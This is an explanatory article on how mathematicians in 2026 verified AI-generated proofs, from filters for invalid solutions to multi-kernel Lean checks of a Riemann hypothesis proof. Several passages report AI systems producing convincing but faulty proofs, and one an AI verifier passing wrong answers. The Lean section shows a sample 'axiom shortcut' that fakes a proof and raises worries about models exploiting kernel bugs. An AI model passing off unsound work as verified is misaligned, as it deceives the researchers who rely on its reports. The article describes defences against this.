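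When the cutoff was set to reject at most 5 percent of valid solutions, voting rejected 35.9 percent of the invalid ones and OSVerify rejected 58.0 percent. Training the validator further raised OSVerify's rate to 62.3 percent. Nie and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same solutions on which they measured these rates, so a filter with a fixed cutoff may do somewhat worse on new proofs.

### How many reviews a filter saves

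Let *p* be the share of solutions that are valid, TNR (the true negative rate) the share of invalid solutions that the filter rejects, and FNR (the false negative rate) the share of valid solutions that it wrongly rejects. Out of *N* solutions, *Np*(1 − FNR) valid ones and *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) invalid ones reach the experts. Dividing the total by the number of valid ones gives

reviews per valid solution kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)).

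With 1,000 solutions and *p* = 0.02, for example, there are 20 valid solutions and 980 invalid ones. At a TNR of 0.58 and an FNR of 0.05, the filter keeps 19 valid solutions and lets through about 412 invalid ones. Experts then review about 431 solutions, or about 23 for each valid one. The table compares this with a case in which 35 of 94 solutions are valid, and with the voting filter at the same FNR.

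| Valid share | No filter | Voting | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 94 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 percent | 50 | 34 | 23 |

The filter saves one review per valid solution kept when valid solutions are common, and 27 when they are rare (*p* = 0.02). In the rare case, 22 of the 23 remaining reviews still go to invalid solutions. To reach two reviews per valid solution, a filter would have to reject about 98 percent of the invalid ones.

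The formula counts every review equally, although some take much longer than others. A filter will tend to catch the obvious mistakes and leave subtle ones, such as ChatGPT's error in Problem 5. At these rates, the filter reduces the number of wrong proofs experts read for each valid one by a factor of about 2.3. If the remaining wrong proofs take more than 2.3 times as long to reject as the average one did before, the filter saves no time. Nie and colleagues counted reviews but did not time them, so their results don't show whether the filter saves time.

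### Pseudo-formalization

Splitting a proof into parts works better when each part makes sense by itself. Pseudo-formalization, which Slim Barkallah, First Proof's Mohammed Abouzaid and others proposed in 2026, rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks in ordinary mathematical language and has a model check each one. A very simple block might look like this:

```
Given:  n is an even whole number.
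Claim:  n² is divisible by 4.
Proof:  Write n = 2k. Then n² = 4k².
```

Someone can check this block without reading the rest of the proof. But if the rewriting drops the first line, the claim becomes false, and the checker will reject a correct proof. Nie and colleagues warn that judging parts in isolation can produce such false alarms, and their tests suggest the problem is real.

The test used Hard2Verify, a set of competition-level solutions that mathematicians had labeled step by step. Pseudo-formalization with repeated voting rejected 89.6 percent of the invalid solutions when up to 5 percent of the valid ones could be wrongly rejected. When no valid solution could be rejected, no cutoff rejected any invalid ones. Adding OSVerify's validator, which reviews each objection with access to the whole proof, raised the rejection rate to 94.4 percent with the 5 percent allowance and 92.6 percent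 without it.

OSVerify's own way of splitting proofs reached only 84.7 percent and 83.2 percent on the same set, so the self-contained blocks helped models find errors. It is unclear how much of this benefit would carry over to research proofs. At the 5 percent limit, OSVerify rejected far fewer of the invalid solutions to First Proof problems than of those in Hard2Verify. Pseudo-formalization also has no kernel, so a language model still has to judge every block.

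### If the filter and the generator miss the same errors

A filter's TNR depends on which errors the proofs contain. If a system has already used a similar model to check its drafts, most of the errors the filter could catch are gone before it starts. In the worst case, the filter rejects none of the remaining wrong proofs but still rejects 5 percent of the valid ones. At *p* = 0.02, experts would then need 52.6 reviews per valid solution, compared with 50 without a filter. A filter reduces the number of reviews per valid solution only if its TNR is higher than its FNR.

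The Google DeepMind sweep of the Erdős problems was partly in this situation, since an AI verifier had passed all 137 of its wrong answers before experts saw them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues went further and relied on a model's verdicts in their own trials. Their harness recorded nine problems as fully solved in each of the June and October sets. The nine from June include Problem 4, on which, according to the human referees, no system had made substantial progress. The team cautions that these verdicts are not the same as expert validation.

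OSVerify also missed more than a third of the invalid First Proof solutions, even under the loosest limit on rejecting valid ones. With the trained validator, it rejected 57.8 percent of the invalid solutions when it could reject no valid ones, 62.3 percent when it could reject 5 percent of valid ones, and 62.7 percent when it could reject 10 percent. The most likely reason is that error proposal never found the fatal mistake in the proofs it missed, since validation only checks errors that have already been proposed.

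A filter that searches differently from the generator can still find errors that others overlooked. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with more powerful models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, although the main conclusions held after revisions. In a paper on a number-theory conjecture open for over 50 years, it found an error that people and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed. These results don't show how many errors OSVerify missed.

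To measure that, experts have to referee a sample of unfiltered proofs, and do so again when a new generator makes different mistakes. This takes a lot of expert time when valid proofs are rare. At *p* = 0.02, finding 20 valid proofs takes about 1,000 full reviews, or about 1,500 person-days at the June rate. Human-written proofs are an easier source of valid examples, and Nie and colleagues used official solutions for this purpose in one of their competition benchmarks. But the invalid solutions there came from AI models, so a filter could score well partly by telling human writing from machine writing.

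## Two refuted conjectures: unit distances and the Jacobian

First Proof's referees had to follow a whole argument to judge each machine proof. People can confirm some results with far less reading, depending on what the machine produces. In 2026, AI systems refuted two conjectures that had each been open for 80 years or more. Only people trained in algebraic number theory could check the proof that refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture was refuted by three short polynomials that a student can check with calculus, although at first nobody could explain why they worked.

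### Points at distance 1

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs, among *n* points in the plane, can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Rescaling the grid gives more. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, at offsets (±5, 0), (0, ±5), (±3, ±4) and (±4, ±3). Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts these 12 neighbors at distance 1, which makes about 6*n* pairs. Shrinking it by a factor of √1105 instead gives 32 neighbors and about 16*n* pairs, but the grid has to be larger for most points to be far enough from the edge to have all 32.

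Erdős got *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, for some constant *C*, by choosing the best distance for each *n*. The exponent falls toward 1 extremely slowly as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed *δ* above zero, *n* points have fewer than *n*^(1 + *δ*) such pairs once *n* is large enough. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this. For some fixed *δ* above zero, there are infinitely many *n* for which *n* points can have at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) such pairs. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems.

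The construction starts from Erdős's grid and treats each point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*. In this number system, 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1. Primes that factor therefore produce steps of length 1. The model used larger systems, called number fields, in which a single prime can have many factors and produce many such steps.

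Each number in one of these fields corresponds to a point in each of *f* planes. The proof takes the numbers whose points lie within a fixed radius in every plane, then keeps only their points in one plane. It uses fields in which a number of length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number therefore moves a point by distance 1 in every plane, and the result stays in the collection unless the point was close to the edge in some plane. As *f* grows, the number of points and the average number of neighbors at distance 1 both grow exponentially. For example, if there were *n* = 1,000^*f* points with 2^*f* neighbors each, each point would have about *n*^0.1 neighbors, and the number of pairs would grow like *n*^1.1.

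In most sequences of fields, the numbers become so sparse as *f* grows that this gain disappears. A 1960s theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields in which the sparseness stays bounded and the chosen primes still factor completely.

### What the nine mathematicians did

OpenAI had outside mathematicians examine the proof before the announcement. Nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with a shorter proof and a personal comment from each. The model's proof used many primes at once and had to balance the number of primes against the sparseness of the fields. Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that high powers of one prime are enough. In the shorter proof, the fields come from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the prime 101 supplies the unit steps. The nine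 also connected the argument to earlier papers that the model's version had not properly credited.

The model's proof gave no value for *δ*, but the simplified proof gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, the number of pairs it guarantees doesn't reach the 2*n* of a plain square grid until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. OpenAI credits Sawin, who wrote the follow-up paper *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), with raising *δ* to 0.014. Even then, *n* needs 22 digits for the guarantee to reach 2*n*. Nobody can draw that many points and count the pairs, so people have to check the proof.

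The companion paper does not report how many hours this work took. Its bibliography cites a web page accessed on May 9, which suggests that the writing began at least 11 days before the announcement. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI approached because he knew the relevant number theory, writes that it "did not take long" to convince himself. Victor Wang thinks that checking went smoothly because the digested argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Timothy Gowers says he lacks the background for a detailed assessment, so the nine people named did not each check the proof independently.

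Melanie Matchett Wood doubts that the solution was much harder to find than to check. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent reading the model's. But they had no reason to look, since most people believed Erdős's conjecture. Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

Jacob Tsimerman's experience counts somewhat against her. He had briefly looked for a counterexample in number fields and considered letting the fields grow, but found the idea too unwieldy. Another deterrent, according to Sawin, is that the calculation gives exactly Erdős's old bound for any one fixed field, so nothing suggests that a different field would help. Tsimerman warns that it is tempting to call a proof obvious after reading it.

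Wood also writes that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. One example came a month later, when ChatGPT gave a polished but faulty answer to First Proof's Problem 5.

### From assumed theorems to a complete Lean proof

Buzzard's first question about the result was whether anyone had formalized it in Lean. Nobody had, he writes on Xena in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), but within a week the company Logical Intelligence sent him a partial version. It assumed the older number theory and proved that the counterexample follows from it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) puts this version at roughly 33,000 lines and describes another, of 14,831 lines, that relies on the same two older results. A reader of either version has to check by hand that the assumed statements match the published ones.

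The assumed part takes more than 100 pages to prove and uses global class field theory. In 2025 Buzzard had thought that formalizing this theory was a fantasy. On June 26, 37 days after the announcement, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI, who had also suggested that Tsimerman look for a counterexample, reported that he had steered the company's model Sol to a proof that assumes only the axioms of mathematics. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, whereas people took nine years to write Mathlib's 2.3 million lines. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, because a Lean file is a program and can damage the computer it runs on.

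A reader can skip those lines but needs to know which theorem they prove. A separate Lean project, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, formalizes a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that for every constant *C* some large sets of *n* points have more than *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs at unit distance. This refutes Erdős's 1946 bound, but it doesn't give the fixed *δ* of OpenAI's theorem, because *C*/log log *n* shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Either project could accurately be called a Lean disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and only the exponent in the formal statement distinguishes them. With *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, a person checking Alpöge's version only has to read one file, which states the theorem using only Mathlib.

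### The Jacobian conjecture and three polynomials

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, each entry a polynomial in the inputs. For example, (*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* + *x*²) sends (2, 1) to (2, 5). A map's Jacobian matrix lists its partial derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. In the example, the rows are (1, 0) and (2*x*, 1). The determinant of this matrix, called the Jacobian determinant, measures how much the map magnifies a tiny region. Where it is not zero, the map sends different nearby points to different outputs. In the example, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 2*x* = 1. The example map is also reversible everywhere, since (*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* − *x*²) undoes it.

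Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map on complex numbers is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it. A complex polynomial that is never zero is constant, so the hypothesis only requires that, close to any given point, the map sends different points to different points. The conjecture is therefore that such a map also sends different points to different points when they are far apart. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces an earlier version to Ludwig Kraus in 1884.

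On July 19 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The outputs are

*P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

To confirm it, a person has to establish that the determinant is a constant other than zero and that two different inputs give the same output. The second part takes a few minutes by hand. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an *x* or *y* vanishes, leaving *P* = −1/4, *Q* = 0 and *R* = 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so

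*P* = −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*Q* = −3/2 + 3 × 1/4 × 13/2 − 3 × 9/4 × 1/2 = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

*R* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Changing the signs of *x* and *y* leaves *P* unchanged and reverses the signs of *Q* and *R*. Since *Q* and *R are both 0 here, (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three inputs.

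The determinant takes more work because it involves nine derivatives. The special case *y* = 0 shows how the terms cancel. The matrix is then

```
[ 0            3xz         1    ]
[ 3z           1 + 6x²z    3x   ]
[ 2 − 3x²z     −3x²        −x³  ]
```

and its determinant is −2 + 18*x*²*z* − 18*x*²*z* + 18*x*⁴*z*² − 18*x*⁴*z*², which is −2. For all *x*, *y* and *z* at once, a few lines of Python do the algebra exactly:

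```
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand
x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
u = 1 + x*y
F = Matrix([u**3*z + y**2*u*(3*u + 1),
            y + 3*x*u**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(3*u + 1),
            2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
```

The program prints −2. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed on July 20 that the map is a counterexample, using Isabelle, another proof assistant. Others published Lean checks the same day.

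### Why one check took minutes

The logical form of the conjectures explains more of the difference in checking than the difficulty of finding the answers does, since both conjectures were famous and had been open for decades. The Jacobian conjecture is about every map, so one counterexample is enough to refute it, and this one fits on three lines. Erdős's conjecture allows exceptions as long as *n* is not too large, so refuting it takes an infinite family of arrangements, which people can't check without a proof.

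A third disproof from the same summer falls between the two. In a group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. About 60 years earlier, Alexander Grothendieck had asked whether the same kind of rule holds for group schemes, which generalize groups. In July a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page counterexample that Sol had found. Buzzard refused to read machine-written prose and asked for Lean code instead, which Fable produced within four hours. He then confirmed in less than five minutes that the formal statement was that a counterexample exists, that it used only concepts from Mathlib, and that the proof compiled.

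| Question | What refutes it | Complete Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (1946) | An infinite family of point sets | 1.2 million lines, after 37 days |
| Grothendieck's question (about 60 years old) | One group scheme | 1,076 lines, within four hours of the request |
| Jacobian conjecture (1939) | Three polynomials and two inputs | Same day |

Formalization moved most of the checking to a computer in all three cases, but it saved people little work in the last one, which needed little checking anyway. Nobody has to trust the machine that found the certificate, just as nobody has to trust the machine that factored a number. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample, which anyone who has computed the determinant can ignore.

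No single map could have proved the Jacobian conjecture, even if it had been true. A claim that an AI system will never take some harmful action has the same form. One recorded instance of the action refutes the claim, but a machine can convince people that the claim is true only by giving them an argument to read.

### Where the polynomials come from

Computing the determinant shows that it is −2 but doesn't explain why. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant of a map of degree 7 can have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients have to be zero, while a polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He called the cancellation a "massive miracle". Two days after the announcement, he reworked a geometric explanation that someone had posted online into one that needs little algebraic geometry.

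The map turns out to be multiplication in disguise. Take a linear polynomial *L* = *as* + *bt* and a quadratic one *M* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*², and multiply them to get a cubic. Most cubics are products of three different linear factors. Any of the three can serve as *L*, with the other two combined into *M*, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The three inputs that Alpöge's map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0) are the three ways of splitting *s*²*t* − *t*³/4, which equals *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2):

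| Input (*x*, *y*, *z*) | *L* | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | *t* | *s*² − *t*²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − *t*/2 | *st* + *t*²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −*s* − *t*/2 | −*st* + *t*²/2 |

In general, *L* is *xs* + (1 + *xy*)*t*, which explains the repeated 1 + *xy* in the formulas. The output *P* is the cubic's coefficient of *t*³, and *Q* and *R* are twice its coefficients of *st*² and *s*³. The remaining coefficient, that of *s*²*t*, is always 1.

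The same picture explains why nearby inputs have different products. Multiplying *L* by a number *λ* and dividing *M* by it doesn't change the product, so Tao fixes *λ* by requiring the resultant, *a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c*, to equal 1. This works because the rescaling multiplies the resultant by *λ*. The resultant is zero exactly when *L* and *M* share a factor, so the requirement also keeps *L* different from both factors of *M*. If the cubic then changes slightly, its three factors move slightly, and we can still tell which one came from *L*. Two different pairs that are close together therefore can't have the same product, and the determinant is never zero.

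The pairs have five coefficients. Setting the resultant and the cubic's *s*²*t* coefficient to 1 leaves three dimensions, the same number the cubic has once that coefficient is fixed. But the conjecture is about maps on ordinary three-dimensional space, and a set defined by two equations usually has some other shape. Tao showed by calculation that polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z* describe this set completely and can be reversed. There are three essentially different ways to impose a condition of this kind on the cubic, and only one gives ordinary space. Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

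His account does show where the intuition behind the conjecture failed. When two factors of the cubic approach each other, one would expect two of the three inputs to collide, which cannot happen when the determinant is nonzero. Instead, *λ* grows to keep the resultant of those pairs at 1 when it would otherwise approach zero. If the resultant would otherwise be 1/1,000, *λ* has to be 1,000. As *λ* grows, the inputs go to infinity without meeting.

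Others quickly extended the example. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on July 20. For every whole number n from 3 up, the family contains a map that sends n typical inputs to one output. On July 23 Speyer explained the counterexamples using tangent lines to a curve. In Alpöge's example, three tangents to a cubic curve pass through a typical point of the plane, and each gives one of the inputs. Gao generalized this idea from curves to higher-dimensional surfaces and found new types of counterexamples in four and five dimensions.

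Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, September 2026) starts from the fact that *R* factors as *x*(2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*). No output of a reversible map can factor, because substituting the inverse map would turn it into a single variable, which is not a product of two nonconstant polynomials. He therefore took the simple factorable polynomial *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* as one output and looked for two others that would make the determinant constant, making the simplest choice at each step. The last unknown had to satisfy 9*λ*² + 12*λ* + 4 = 0, so *λ* = −2/3, and the result was Alpöge's map with its variables rescaled.

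The derivation uses only elementary algebra, but van den Essen chose the starting polynomial after seeing the machine's answer. The derivation therefore shows that people could have reached the answer this way, but not whether anyone would have.

Factoring cubics also covers a case that the verified formula does not. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the determinant −2 is zero, so Alpöge's polynomials don't give a counterexample there. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives a map with determinant 1 that refutes a version of the conjecture for that arithmetic, and shows how to recover the map from the factorization of a cubic, with the same coefficient set to 1. Neither map settles the original conjecture in two dimensions, which *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) still listed as open in November.

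## The Riemann hypothesis: certified by computer before people understood it

People could check the Jacobian counterexample in minutes and explain it within days. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Independent checks had confirmed it by the next day, but nobody could explain it, including Alpöge. An earlier proof had also been too large to referee, and mathematicians took more than a decade to settle it by computer.

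### Referees who were 99 percent certain

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that consisted of some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). After years of work, a panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* was "99% certain" of the proof but could not check all the calculations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat.

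The proof had stalled, although almost everyone believed it. In 2003, while the referees were still at work, Hales had started a project called Flyspeck to formalize the whole proof, and it was completed in August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that it took about 20 work-years to produce some 500,000 lines. At 1,800 hours a year, that is 36,000 hours for one accepted result, not counting the referees' time.

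### From 20 work-years to 11 days

AI systems now do most of this translation. In September 2025, when the company Math Inc. used one to formalize the prime number theorem, people still had to step in whenever it got stuck. Hales and Fukui describe how quickly that changed:

| Theorem | Formalized by | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Hales and his team | 500,000 | 20 work-years |
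| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | Math Inc.'s AI, March 2026 | 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | Announced about a week after the 8-dimensional case |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude, September 2026 | 13 million | 11 days |

In 2024, Kevin Buzzard began a funded five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude finished its own formalization, largely by itself, less than halfway through that period. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), people were by then so used to such news that it "hardly caused a stir".

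Line counts exaggerate the change. Flyspeck produced about 110 lines per working day and Claude produced 1.2 million, but machine-written proofs are often far longer than necessary. Their size also makes them harder to check. Buzzard recalls on Xena that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the outside check relied on the company's hardware.

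The formalizers in the Kepler and Fermat projects started from proofs that people had written and experts believed. No such proof existed for the Riemann hypothesis.

### A release without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line. Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note. Fukui reports that Alpöge did not write a paper because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post a huge document that nobody could read. In the note, he wrote that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

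Three months earlier, Claude had found a smaller result about the zeta function while working on the hypothesis. Anthropic describes a more conventional procedure for that result. Claude wrote a paper, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the work to understand it while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean proof.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the note, which describes how Claude and Alpöge divided the work. It took about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. Alpöge knew a much easier problem in which two quite different ideas worked well together, and he steered the search toward a similar situation for the Riemann hypothesis. His model was an argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves an analogous hypothesis with certain polynomials in place of whole numbers.

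Stepanov's argument uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a tenfold zero as ten. If the polynomial has a tenfold zero at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians can use derivatives to check whether a zero is repeated, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the argument does not carry over to them directly.

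The ideas from the easier problem led the two of them to a substitute, a long chain of theta lifts. These operations turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another, and each lift replaces one repetition. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is about √*X* lifts for a sum over prime powers up to *X*, or 1,000 when *X* is a million. Alpöge writes that this choice would astonish other mathematicians the most, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In 2021, networks had only been used to highlight parts of a diagram, and mathematicians had supplied the ideas.

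### The lines that people had to read

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any machine-written Lean proof. In Torres's summary, they are whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether the proof exploits a kernel bug. Only the first question requires a person to read mathematics.

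He had reason to put it first. Of the roughly 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, he found about 38 in which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that it did. *The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, reports a similar problem after applying his questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

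For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. With its variables renamed and its layout changed, it looks like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) →
    z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number *z*, and *z* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *z* is ½. The first exception is needed because zeta is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians have always set these "trivial" zeros aside.

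The second exception arises because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, while zeta becomes infinite at 1. Mathlib's construction involves 1/(1 − *s*), and Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0, which gives zeta a value of about −0.977 at 1. If that value had been 0, an early version of the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed this risk, and David Loeffler and Michael Stoll proved that the value is not zero. The current version excludes 1 anyway. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* includes a Lean proof that the exclusion makes no difference.

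So experts had argued over these lines before there was any proof to check against them. Someone who trusts Mathlib's definition of zeta only has to read the statement. Without that definition, they could have had to read thousands of lines, as with the Hodge conjecture.

A reader who distrusts the definition has another option. Fukui reports that Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, used separately formalized theorems to connect the result to inequalities that don't mention zeta. One of these, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, holds for every whole number *n* exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true:

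*σ*(*n*) ≤ *H* + *e*^*H* ln *H*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*.

Here *σ*(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*. For *n* = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A mistake in the formal definition of zeta would probably have broken the link to this inequality, so proving the link is a good test of the definition.

### Dirichlet L-functions: statements from the same source as the proof

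The release also proved the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe how primes divide among remainders. One of them is

1 − 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* − 1/7^*s* + …,

which equals Catalan's constant at *s* = 2. It carries information about how many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and how many leave 3.

Mathlib defines these functions, but the three formal statements about their zeros came with the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. To trust the other theorems as well, a person has to read about 20 lines in total.

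Small details in these statements matter. Two of them cover zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. The simplest L-function for remainders modulo 2 is (1 − 1/2^*s*) times zeta, and its first factor is zero at every whole-number multiple of about 9.06*i*, including 0, where the real part is 0. If the author had written "at least 0" instead of "more than 0", the statement would have been false, so no proof of it could have passed. A slip that restricted the theorem to prime moduli could have gone unnoticed, because the narrower theorem would still be true and provable.

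Fukui argues that a statement chosen by the proof's own author needs more scrutiny than one that others wrote in advance. Artificial Wasteland went through the Dirichlet statements clause by clause, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to his explanation of why they match what mathematicians mean. This is still much less scrutiny than Mathlib's statement about zeta has had through years of use.

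### Compiling, comparing and rechecking

Machines could answer Buzzard's other three questions, and people started running the checks at once. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the times at which his own finished on November 20:

| Time (UTC) | Check |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| about 18:17 | Lean's kernel accepted every file |
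| 19:05 | nanoda, a kernel written independently in another language, accepted the whole proof |
| 21:19 | con-leche, a kernel with its own correctness proof, accepted the whole proof and matched all five statements |
| about 21:55 | lean4lean, another kernel, accepted every file |

The compilation answered the second question. By the next afternoon, dozens of people had reported the same result, and all their machines had produced the same raw export of the proof.

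Compiling is not enough, because code can compile and still prove nothing. A dishonest author could write:

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

Lean accepts this because the first line assumes what the second has to prove. An author could also alter a definition so that a familiar name meant something easier to prove. To answer the third question, members of the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Sutherland found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte.

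The fourth question had become more pressing over the summer. In July, a false disproof of a well-known conjecture got past both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof needed two unrelated bugs to pass, so checking with several kernels still works if all are up to date. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked. But strong models had become good at finding bugs, and people were worried.

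Joachim Breitner's answer was con-leche, which comes with a proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory. Unless set theory is contradictory, con-leche's algorithm therefore cannot accept a proof of a false statement. This rules out mistakes in the kernel's own code. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that bugs could remain in the compiler and other software that con-leche runs on, so Breitner also produced con-ron, a version in Rust. The releases of both that shipped with Lean neither accepted nor rejected Alpöge's proof, because they could not process one of its definitions. Newer versions accepted the proof.

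The kernels were not fully independent of the proof's author, because the same family of models helped to write the proof, build one of the kernels and run others. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks. This would be a serious weakness if the verdict depended on con-leche alone, but Lean's own kernel and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, also accepted the proof, and anyone who has a computer with enough memory can rerun them.

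Nobody has published the total human time. If 50 people each spent a full day, that would be about 1 percent of Flyspeck's labor, and most of it would have gone into repeating the same checks. This estimate excludes the years that volunteers put into Mathlib, which now has more than 700 contributors. They had done the slow part of the work in advance, for all of mathematics rather than for this one theorem.

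### What people understood by the end of November

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter rewrite of the proof, covering the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, or 112,827 lines in all, roughly 150 times fewer than the original and well below Flyspeck's 500,000. Rubinstein finished checking it the next day, after six kernels had accepted it in a five-hour run.

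The statements in the new version have the same wording but use a newer release of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions were unchanged but some lower-level ones were different, and noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. A theorem's meaning can in principle change when the library it depends on changes, so someone has to repeat this comparison as Mathlib grows.

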